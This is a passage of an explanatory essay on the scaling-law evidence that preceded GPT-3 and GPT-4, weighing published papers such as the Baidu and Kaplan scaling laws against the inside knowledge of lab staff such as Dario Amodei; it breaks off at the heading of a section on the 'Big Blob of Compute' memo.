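# What believers in scaling knew before GPT-3 and GPT-4: published evidence and inside knowledge

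## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and what counts as evidence about them

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models, programs that write text, which OpenAI announced in 2019, 2020 and 2023. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept almost the same design as GPT-2 but increased the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power, which is called scaling. Before each model appeared, some researchers and writers, the scaling believers, expected scaling to keep bringing large gains in ability. Skeptics expected the gains to fade, or to fall short of real understanding. GPT-3 and GPT-4 mostly confirmed what the believers expected, and people still argue about whether the believers read public evidence better than everyone else or had evidence that others could not see.

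### Language models, parameters, compute and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Most tokens are words or parts of words. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, the model's only training objective was to predict the next word, given all the previous words in some text. OpenAI trained it this way on 8 million web pages. To write, the model picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and predicts again. Learning to predict text can also teach a model other skills, because web pages contain examples of many tasks. On a page where French sentences follow their English originals, a model that has learned some translation will predict the next word better.

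The model is a neural network, essentially a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. Training runs text through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the word that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced it.

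Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, also mostly from OpenAI, estimate it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) at six operations per parameter per token of training text, two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³, operations. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years.

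Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. It is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69. With a probability of 1/10 the loss would be 2.30, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test text that predates the modern internet, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had one of 20.5, which correspond to losses of about 3.58 and 3.02.

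### What OpenAI released, and when

Who could have known what about these models depends on the month. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model, citing the risk of deceptive and abusive text. It published the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). Andrews, the head of a technology consultancy, lists the later dates in a blog post, *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (2026). The post is a secondary source, but there is support for its key date for GPT-4, August 2022. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long main phase of training on text, about seven months before release, which also points to August 2022. Shlegeris founded the AI safety group Redwood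 Research and does not work at a lab.

| Date | Event | What any outsider could get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | Technical paper, chosen samples, a much smaller model | OpenAI |
| May 2019 | OpenAI shares the larger GPT-2 models with selected partners | A model with 345 million parameters | OpenAI |
| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 | The 1.5-billion-parameter model and its code | OpenAI; The Next Web |
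| January 2020 | Scaling-law paper | The paper | Andrews |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper | The paper, with results and samples | Brown and colleagues |
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI lets a limited group use GPT-3 through a private interface | Examples that users posted online | Andrews |
| August 2022 | Outside experts begin testing GPT-4 | Nothing official | Andrews |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches the chatbot ChatGPT | The chatbot itself | Andrews |
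| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The model | Andrews |

The delay in access to GPT-3 limited outsiders more than the delay with GPT-2. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, other groups had already released larger models, as OpenAI acknowledged. Anyone could read GPT-3's results in May 2020, but few people outside the company could try the model themselves.

### The loss claim and the capability claim

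Believers in scaling made two forecasts that are easy to confuse. The loss claim is that loss will keep falling along a fitted curve as models grow. The capability claim is that falling loss will bring new, useful abilities. Some skeptics accepted the loss claim but rejected the capability claim.

Kaplan and colleagues supplied evidence for the claim about loss. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly, by about 5 percent with each doubling of the parameters, with no sign that the trend was changing at the largest sizes. They also wrote that they expected larger models to "perform better", but loss was their main measure of performance. Their paper doesn't show what new abilities a model would gain from a 5 percent cut in loss.

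Brown and colleagues tested both claims by training eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the 175 billion of GPT-3. The loss curve held for a further hundredfold increase in compute, with at most a slight departure. They were concerned that the lower loss might come only from better modelling of accidental details of the training text, so they also ran the models on more than two dozen sets of language tasks. In the few-shot setting, the input typically included 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model had no further training.

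GPT-3's results supported the capability claim unevenly, in a pattern nobody could have predicted from the loss curve. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must use the context of a passage to supply its last word, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent, up from a previous best of 68.0. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9 percent, below the 36.6 percent of a much smaller model that other researchers had trained for the task. It also did poorly on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

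On LAMBADA, giving worked examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points but raised GPT-3's by 10, so a researcher with only small models would have concluded that the technique was harmful. Before GPT-3, LAMBADA had also been evidence for the skeptics. Going from a model of 8 billion parameters to one of 17 billion had improved the score by only 1.5 percent, and researchers whom Brown and colleagues cite concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Their argument could hold even if loss kept falling smoothly as models grew.

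The independent writer Gwern Branwen, who believed in scaling but did not work at OpenAI, thought the curves showed that loss could fall much further. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he left open which abilities each further drop would bring. He also noticed that standard test scores did not prepare readers for what GPT-3 could write, such as jokes and mostly working programming tutorials, and he urged people to read samples. If he was right, using a model gives evidence about its abilities that published scores leave out, and OpenAI's staff could get that evidence first.

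### Published, semi-private and privileged evidence

Published evidence means the papers, posts, released models and public demonstrations that any reader could see at the time. The scaling-law paper of January 2020 is a clear example.

Privileged evidence is what only staff or chosen guests could get, such as unreleased models, unpublished results and the experience of working in a lab. GPT-4 was privileged evidence in the months after its pretraining ended. Shlegeris says he would have liked to know about it then, because it was qualitatively more intelligent than one might have expected.

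A good deal of information is semi-private and spreads by rumour, friendship, invitation-only trials or leaks. OpenAI's partner programme for GPT-2 is a documented example. From May 2019 the company shared the 1.5-billion-parameter model with people in AI and security who were studying its effects on society. They could try whatever prompts they liked, while everyone else had samples that OpenAI had chosen by hand, along with its admission that a good one usually took a few tries. Talk is harder to document. In a comment on the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalls a confidential talk in 2018 at which about two hosts wanted to take seriously the idea that powerful AI might come soon, and asked the audience to keep that quiet. The comment was written years afterwards and gives no names, so it shows at most that such circles existed.

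A finding can move from one category to another. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them in March 2022. Those laws corrected the earlier view of how much text a model of a given size needs, so for some months believers at those two companies had a better forecasting tool than believers elsewhere. GPT-3 was in two categories at once in mid-2020, when the paper was public but only people OpenAI had approved could use the model.

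### The dispute over foresight and access

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. He wrote that others had derided them as crazy a few years before, but that they "trusted the trendlines" and so predicted the recent advances correctly. He thus credited them with judgment, but he also listed "SF-gossip" among his own sources, along with public information, his own ideas and general knowledge of the field. By his own account, then, at least some of what he knew was semi-private.

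Some of the credit comes from former doubters. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews recalls going as a journalist to a 2015 conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good by careful reasoning about evidence, and finding it preoccupied with AI risk. He wrote a critical article, partly because he thought mainstream institutions would be reacting if the danger were real, and he now says he was wrong. OpenAI did not yet exist at the time of the conference, so no unreleased GPT model could have tipped anyone off. But Matthews credits these people with being open to the idea that AI might improve fast and matter enormously. That is a much looser forecast than the claim that language models would keep improving with size, and his testimony alone does not show that they predicted this.

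Andrews considers whether believers in scaling had better access to evidence. He raises the suspicion that early investors either were reckless with other people's money or had "access to something the rest of us didn't". He ends up rejecting it, arguing that internal demonstrations convinced people sooner but that the published evidence was enough to act on. His timeline complicates this conclusion, because the people he describes at the decisive point understood the scaling laws and had also seen demonstrations inside OpenAI or Google.

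In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from late 2024, the industry critics Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor grant that insiders see how unreleased models perform, but think this gives them a few months' lead at most. They urge journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders, who they say have commercial reasons to talk up scaling and live in a bubble of their own hype. Shlegeris is far more worried about powerful AI than they are, but his estimate of the advantage is similar. His median guess is that joining a leading lab would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

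Neither estimate applies easily to 2020 or 2022. Narayanan and colleagues base their estimate of a few months on the number of companies close to the state of the art in 2024, whereas GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier non-sparse model (sparse models use only part of the network at a time). Shlegeris is comparing a lab employee with himself, and he hears the rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time. An ordinary reader in 2020 was much further behind the insiders. Shlegeris also thinks the insiders' lead has been shrinking, and doubts that OpenAI could now keep a leading model unreleased for seven months.

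There are four competing answers. Andrews's is that published results were enough, and that most of the industry had the same papers and dismissed them. If so, careful readers with no inside contacts should have been able to predict GPT-3. Branwen's experience is some evidence against this. He had followed the scaling papers but still thought the curves had started to bend and that going far beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, and GPT-3 surprised him.

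The opposite view is that believers in scaling had an advantage because lab staff worked with each model before anyone else and could see abilities that no paper had yet described. This is most plausible for GPT-4, which outsiders could not use for about seven months after it was trained.

Another possibility is that believers and skeptics had much the same evidence, but believers were more willing to stake money and careers on it. Matthews's story fits this explanation best, since the people he met in 2015 had little evidence beyond argument and extrapolation.

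The remaining answer is that the skeptics' doubt was reasonable given the public evidence, even though it turned out to be wrong. Before May 2020, a reader could accept every curve in Kaplan and colleagues' paper and still question whether lower loss would make models much more capable. Brown and colleagues spent most of their paper on that question.

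## The view that published results were enough to foresee GPT-3

Andrews argues that the published results were enough for someone with no contacts at any lab to foresee GPT-3. Between December 2017 and February 2020, researchers at Baidu, OpenAI, MIT, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft published evidence that bigger networks with more training data make better predictions. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues supplied formulas that anyone could apply with a calculator to a model a hundred times the size of GPT-2. This is a strong case for the loss claim but a much weaker one for the capability claim. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* best shows both the strength and the weakness, because he argues that all of this was easy to predict but admits that he did not predict it.

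### Papers and posts from 2017 to early 2020

The earliest of the papers came from the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of the same data, roughly doubling the amount each time. For each subset they searched for the best model size, then measured the model's error on data they had kept back. The work took the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics processor.

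In all four areas the error followed a power law, which means that multiplying the data by some factor always multiplies the error by the same other factor, wherever on the curve one starts. For models that predict the next word, the fitted formula is

loss = α × m^(−0.0656)

where m is the amount of training text and α is a constant that depends on the model. Doubling the text cuts loss by 4.4 percent, and ten times the text cuts it by 14 percent. Three rather different network designs gave almost exactly the same exponent. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it any steeper.

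Hestness and colleagues concluded that in many real settings, simply scaling up the data and the model would probably improve accuracy by a predictable amount. This was the claim about loss, made more than two years before GPT-3. But a skeptic could cite the same numbers, because with an exponent that small, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much text. The Baidu group also warned that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. They expected every curve to flatten eventually at an error no model could get below, though none of theirs had reached it.

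When the language models began to fall short of the curve on the largest slices, the researchers attributed this to poor tuning, and changing the training settings usually closed a good part of the gap. So a bend in a scaling curve may only mean that nobody has yet worked out how to train the big model properly.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave outsiders a way to think about a separate question, how much extra computing anyone would pay for. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. It said that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". It also argued that it would be a mistake to be confident the growth would stop soon, since the biggest runs used hardware costing a few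 million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Within two months, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) called this growth astoundingly fast and worked through what it would lead to.

The trend was a poor forecast. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3 is consistent with that finding. By Branwen's figures, it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (each 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), slightly less than twice the previous record of 1,860, set by AlphaGo Zero.

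A careful reader could still have learned from OpenAI's post that by 2018 a company had used about half as much compute as GPT-3 eventually would on a program for playing Go. Nobody had published a language model that used close to that much. A large company could clearly afford to train something like GPT-3 if it thought that a model trained on text would repay the cost.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, gave some reason to expect that a larger model would do better. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models of the same design, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and tested each on a range of tasks without further training (zero-shot). Scores rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of model size. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that OpenAI later used to test GPT-3, the smallest model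 did no better than the 1 percent scored by a simple program that gives the most common answer to each type of question. The largest scored 4.1 percent. It could also translate a little French into English, which surprised the researchers because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, draws the connection to Baidu's work. It describes its own results as much noisier, but says they suggest that similar trends hold for individual tasks and continue past a billion parameters. It also reports that even the largest model still underfit its training text, meaning it had not learned everything the text could teach it. This was public evidence, in February 2019, that there was room to go further. But the paper reports that GPT-2's summaries of news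 articles barely beat picking three sentences at random, and that for practical purposes its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

A month later, Sutton (2019) published *The Bitter Lesson*, which served as a manifesto for believers in scaling. Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), argued that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation work best in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge about the only way to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, massively more computation becomes available.

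Sutton's argument is persuasive as history, but it is hard to turn into a forecast of GPT-3. His rule gives no dates or quantities. It favours language models only for a reader who already thinks predicting text is one of the general methods, and many people in 2019 thought predicting text was a parlour trick.

The most underrated item on the list may be the work of a group based mainly at MIT. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained networks of many sizes on many amounts of data, for both images and text, and fitted one function to the results. Its core is

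error ≈ a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is a floor. (A further adjustment handles models so small that they can only guess.) If only the data grows, the term for parameters sets a limit on the gains, and the reverse is true if only the model grows. Then they tested whether small models foretell large ones. They fitted the function using models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and predicted the rest. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles the predictions missed the measured values by less than 5 percent on average.

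So people with no access to OpenAI found the regularity for themselves. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that Rosenfeld's group made similar predictions in a paper that came out after the OpenAI work was finished. The MIT evidence is limited by its scale. The biggest language model in those experiments had 41 million parameters, not counting the table that stores a vector for each word, and GPT-3 is more than 4,000 times larger.

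Meanwhile, companies were building bigger models. Nvidia's Megatron-LM had 8 billion parameters, Google's T5 had 11 billion, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, announced in February 2020, had 17 billion. Brown and colleagues later wrote that each increase in size from 100 million parameters upward had brought better text, better results on language tasks, or both. T5 also gave an early sign of how many facts a network can hold. After extra training on the task, it scored 34.5 percent on Natural Questions without looking anything up. Branwen also points to Google's chatbot Meena. Google had published a comparison between Meena's perplexity and people's ratings of how human it sounded, which is rare early evidence linking loss to something a user would notice.

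### The scaling laws of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of network behind all the GPT models, and varied one thing at a time. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from an enlarged version of the collection of web pages OpenAI had assembled for GPT-2. A standard run made 250,000 updates to the parameters, each using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens.

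They then fitted a formula for each thing that could be in short supply.

| What is scarce | Fitted formula for loss | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% | about 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% | about a million-fold |

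The formula for parameters assumes plenty of text and training time, and the formula for text assumes a big enough model. The formula for compute assumes that the lab has split its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text. If a lab increases only one of these, the gains soon shrink. The large constants depend on how one cuts text into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so a forecaster needs the exponents.

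Two other results made the formulas more useful for forecasting. The shape of the network hardly mattered: a wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's own 48-layer shape. A reader could therefore predict the loss of a bigger model without guessing what design changes OpenAI might make. Loss also fell with size on kinds of text the models had not trained on (books, Wikipedia and other web pages), in parallel with the fall on the training text.

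On how to spend a larger budget, the published papers disagreed, and by a lot. In Baidu's fits, the best model size grew more slowly than the text, roughly as the text to the power 0.69 to 0.78. Turned around, a model 117 times larger than GPT-2 would call for somewhere between 450 and 1,000 times as much text. GPT-2 had about 10 billion tokens, so that means several trillion, more than the whole Common Crawl web archive that OpenAI later drew on for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues found that text needed to grow only as the model size to the power 0.74, which comes to 34 times as much. OpenAI in fact trained GPT-3 on about 30 times as many tokens as GPT-2's collection contained. A reader who knew only the Baidu paper could have believed in the curves and still concluded that nobody had the text to follow them that far. (By the standard of the later Chinchilla laws this was too little text, but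 it was good enough for GPT-3.)

Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their laws would stop working. If compute were scaled up as they advised, the formula for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than was possible under the formula for text. The two formulas meet at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7. The researchers expected the trend to break at or before that point, and speculated that a model there might have extracted all the reliable information in text. They stressed that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

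GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, which falls inside that margin. The researchers called the breaking point "still many orders of magnitude away", which was fair at the time, since by their own formula a standard run of their largest model took only about 14 petaflop/s-days. But predicting GPT-3's performance meant extrapolating more than 200-fold, into the region where they thought the curve might flatten. They added that without a theory of why the laws held, it was hard to say when to trust them. So a cautious reader in January 2020 could have accepted the whole paper and still seen a sizeable probability that a model of GPT-3's scale would disappoint.

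### The forecast for GPT-3

The arithmetic is short. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. In comparing the two losses the constant 8.8 × 10¹³ cancels, which leaves

117^(−0.076) = e^(−0.076 × 4.76) ≈ 0.70

so loss should fall by about 30 percent. In absolute terms the formula gives 2.30 for GPT-2 and 1.60 for GPT-3.

This is a little too optimistic, because the formula for parameters assumes that the lab keeps training until the model stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues advised training a larger model instead and stopping while its loss is still about 10 percent above its eventual level, which they calculated to be more efficient. Adding 10 percent to 1.60 gives 1.76, and their formula for compute gives the same figure for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The close match is partly luck, because the constants are rough, but both calculations give a loss a little under a quarter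 below GPT-2's 2.30.

Four months later, the GPT-3 paper included a new fitted curve, 2.57 × C^(−0.048), which gives a loss of 1.73 for 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The January forecast was therefore off by less than 2 percent. That precision should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a broader mix of text than the earlier models, and the curve was fitted to a whole family of models that individually departed from it slightly. Still, this was a remarkably good forecast for a new technology, and anyone could have made it.

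Even Baidu's 2017 formula, which was fitted to a different type of network and a much smaller body of text, would have given a decent estimate. With its exponent of 0.0656, thirty times as much text lowers the loss by 20 percent. But an outsider would have had to guess correctly how much text OpenAI was going to use.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen reports a much bigger drop, with GPT-3 halving GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the two figures are almost certainly in different units. Loss is an average of logarithms, so its size depends on the base. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and the same loss is 1.44 times larger in bits. Branwen's GPT-2 figure is in bits, because he read a perplexity of about 10 off a plot in the paper by Radford and colleagues and took its base-2 logarithm, 3.32. His GPT-3 figure comes from the fitted curve, which is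 almost certainly in nats, because Kaplan and colleagues state their loss in nats and Brown and colleagues present theirs as a continuation of the same trend.

The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, which matches the loss that Kaplan's formula for parameters gives for a model of GPT-2's size. Loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 nats for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3. GPT-2's perplexity was therefore ten, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely next tokens, and GPT-3's was below six.

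The correction strengthens Branwen's larger argument. He calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would lower loss to about 1.24. He described this as a further improvement of roughly 30 percent, after the 50 percent that had produced GPT-3, which makes the next step look smaller than the last. Measured consistently, the next step would cut loss by 28 percent, slightly more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

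### Branwen's argument and his admissions

Looking back in May 2020, Branwen was shocked by how "easily predicted all of this was if you listened to the right people". He mainly meant Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who in 1998 had projected the price of computing forward. Moravec argued that AI had made little progress for 30 of its first 50 years for lack of hardware. Powerful enough supercomputers would exist early on, but their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations, so AI would have to wait until that much computing power became cheap. He expected a $1,000 machine to rank between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and to rival a human in the 2020s. Branwen compares this forecast with AlexNet, which a graduate student trained in 2012 on a machine that cost about $1,500, and with GPT-3, which arrived in 2020.

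Moravec's forecast deserves credit because it was public, came 22 years before GPT-3, and named the right decades. But it was only a loose forecast of GPT-3, since it predicted when computing would become cheap and didn't indicate that the method using it would be text prediction. The price is also only a rough match, because Branwen estimates that GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train, far more than the forecast's $1,000.

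The bigger difficulty is knowing who the right people are. Branwen's list of early believers also includes Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI and are authors of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. An outsider who trusted those two was relying indirectly on privileged evidence. Branwen himself was highly skeptical when he first came across advocates of scaling in 2004. Their arguments seemed like numerology to him, and he says there were then no general algorithms to which one could simply apply more computing power. By his account, the rest of the field regarded the few true believers as deluded fanatics. Advice to listen to the right people would not have helped a reader in 2010 much, because the reader could not yet know who would turn out to be right.

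GPT-3 surprised him. His estimate of its size was off by less than a factor of two, but he misjudged the returns to scale because he gave more weight to a string of large models from different groups (he lists CTRL, Meena, Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and GPipe) than to the scaling papers.

Branwen is a very good test of the idea that reading was enough, because he was about as well read and as sympathetic as an outsider could be. The published evidence conflicted, and he believed the wrong part. A defender of the idea can fairly reply that the published evidence was sufficient and Branwen weighed it badly. Kaplan and colleagues had run controlled experiments, while the six models came from separate teams that used different data and different tests. Any of those teams might have tuned its model badly, as Baidu's researchers found they had done with theirs. Branwen seems to agree that controlled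 experiments are better evidence. In a note to the same essay, he criticises another group for inferring scaling trends from scattered numbers in unrelated papers, which is close to what he had done himself.

Branwen also asks in the essay whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answers, "Not that I know of". Read literally, that is too harsh, since the formulas in Kaplan's paper predicted GPT-3's loss very well, and Branwen himself says elsewhere in the essay that the gains had continued as OpenAI forecast. The answer makes sense if "this" refers to what GPT-3 could do. In a note added in December 2020, he wrote that nobody was on record as having predicted the specific capabilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3, and that almost no researcher would commit to predictions for models of a trillion parameters or more.

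### From loss to abilities

LAMBADA is the best test for checking whether a reader could have predicted abilities by extending published test scores, as Kaplan and colleagues extended the loss. It asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, and it has scores for models of many sizes. The last column of the table gives the average gain per doubling in model size since the previous model.

| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Points gained per doubling |
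|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 model | 117 million | 46.0% | |
| Second GPT-2 model | 345 million | 55.5% | 6.1 |
| Third GPT-2 model | 762 million | 60.1% | 4.1 |
| Full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 3.1 |
| Megatron-LM | 8 billion | 66.5% | 1.4 |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 175 billion | 76.2% | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, with worked examples | 175 billion | 86.4% | 5.5 |

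The GPT-2 scores come from Radford and colleagues and the rest from Brown and colleagues, with Megatron-LM's score calculated from Turing-NLG's 1.5-point lead over it. The comparison is rough because the teams used different training text, but it shows why skeptics could reasonably take LAMBADA as a sign that the benefits of scaling were running out. Gains had shrunk from 6 points per doubling to 1.4, and extending the table at that rate would have predicted about 73 percent for a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-3 scored a little above that zero-shot and far above it when given worked examples.

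Much of the difference comes from how the researchers posed the question. A model that predicts the next word has no way to know that the answer must be the last word of the sentence. The GPT-2 paper had already reported that most of GPT-2's wrong answers were sensible continuations that didn't end the sentence, and that a crude filter against such words raised its score from 52.7 to 63.2 percent. Worked examples solve the problem more neatly, because they show the model what kind of answer is required. With that help, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters outscored the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. So the test format caused part of the slowdown that skeptics cited. A reader of the GPT-2 paper had some reason to suspect this, though a test on a very small model would have been misleading.

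Natural Questions shows a different problem. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of the questions correctly, which OpenAI described as 5.3 times as many as the smallest model. A model with GPT-3's parameter count should score about 10 percent if each doubling in size adds the same number of points, or nearly 90 percent if each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor. GPT-3 with worked examples scored 29.9 percent. A reader could not tell from four small numbers on a plot which of those lines to draw, or whether to draw another between them.

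The loss curve was much smoother than the test scores because loss is averaged over every token in a large body of text, and most tokens are easy to predict. Branwen illustrates this with a sentence of about 70 letters in which a woman eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that has not learned gender will guess between "he" and "she" at random, which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence, that is less than 0.02 bits per letter more than the loss of a model that always gets the pronoun right. The difference would barely show on the loss curve, though a user reading the output would notice it at once.

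The believers' theoretical argument was that once a model has made the easy gains from spelling and common phrases, its remaining loss must come from the hard cases, where good prediction needs facts, logic and some understanding of what people in a story are thinking. Branwen quotes Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who asked as early as 2011 whether a model could learn grammar and facts about the world from the 0.2 bits per letter that separate human guessers from simple statistics.

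He says that before GPT-3 this argument never convinced him. It seemed to prove too much, like other schemes that solve AI in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. A model good enough at prediction would have to be intelligent, but nothing guaranteed that a real model would become that good. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists or an impossibly large network, or the model might have kept learning facts and phrases without ever learning anything deeper. None of the published formulas ruled this out, because a model that only memorised more phrases could also have followed the loss curve for a while.

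Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this gap. They wrote that it would be important to find out whether lower loss meant better results on language tasks, and compared loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show which inventions produced it. They suspected that the smooth curve might hide sudden jumps in ability, but did not say what the jumps would be or at what model size they would come. Brown and colleagues were no bolder in the introduction to the GPT-3 paper. They called it "plausible" that learning from worked examples would improve with scale, as loss had, and described the 175-billion-parameter model as a test of that hypothesis.

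## The view that the believers' edge came from inside the labs

A reader of Kaplan's paper could forecast GPT-3's loss but had little idea what the model would be able to do. The people who decided to build it could also draw on years of making networks bigger and watching what happened, and only some of what they saw ended up in papers.

The strongest case for this explanation is that researchers inside the labs learned from running experiments, even if they had no secret formula. Someone who has scaled up a speech recogniser, a game-playing program and a language model, with the same result each time, has better grounds for expecting it to happen again than someone who has read one polished paper about each. The researcher also knows about the failures. When a curve flattens, a reader can't tell whether the method has reached its limit or somebody chose a bad setting, whereas the researcher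 can change the setting and try again. Branwen compared six large models trained by different groups and thought the gains were fading, but OpenAI's staff could train small and large versions of one model on the same text and see that they weren't.

### From speech recognition to GPT-1

The main witness for this view is Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and left in December 2020 to start Anthropic. He trained in physics and biology. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, he joined Baidu's AI group in November 2014, three years before the group's scaling paper came out.

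He gave the fullest account of what he saw there in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His job was to build the best speech-recognition system he could, with plenty of recordings and plenty of GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in training. He thinks he was lucky, because a young academic has to come up with a clever new idea, whereas he was free to adjust the settings. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and tried new data instead of repeating the old data so much. The results followed very consistent patterns. He didn't know that this was unusual, and assumed it was a fact about speech recognition.

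Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei understood this to mean that a network with good data, enough room and no numerical blunders will keep improving without new clever ideas. He took it as a sign that the pattern he had already seen was general. The remark was semi-private evidence that carried a lot of weight with someone who had seen the pattern and knew who Sutskever was, and very little with anyone else.

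Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and saw the pattern again in its programs for playing the video game Dota 2 and in robotics. Many people took robotics as a counterexample, because data from robots is scarce. But Amodei says that within the data the team did have, performance improved in the same way as before.

Amodei already had an abstract reason to think that text would suit this approach. Like other believers, he expected that predicting text well would eventually require real understanding. GPT-1, the work of his colleague Alec Radford, convinced him. OpenAI had first trained it only to predict text, but with a little extra training it could do different language tasks. Amodei thought this put a good language model "halfway to everywhere".

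Each success in a new area makes it harder for a skeptic to attribute the results to some peculiarity of speech, especially when the areas have as little in common as recorded speech and a video game. This range of successes is the strongest part of the case for inside knowledge, and it covers 2014 to 2017, when few people outside the labs were discussing scaling.

But Baidu's researchers published their part of it. Big Technology mentions a speech-recognition paper in which the team showed that performance rose with model size. Greg Diamos, the colleague who urged Baidu to hire Amodei, co-wrote the December 2017 scaling paper, and he calls the regularity the most significant discovery he has seen in his life. Outsiders who read that paper could see the same kind of curve in four areas, but they lacked the evidence from games and robots, where systems can learn by trial and error instead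 of from a fixed collection of examples.

### The "Big Blob of Compute" memo

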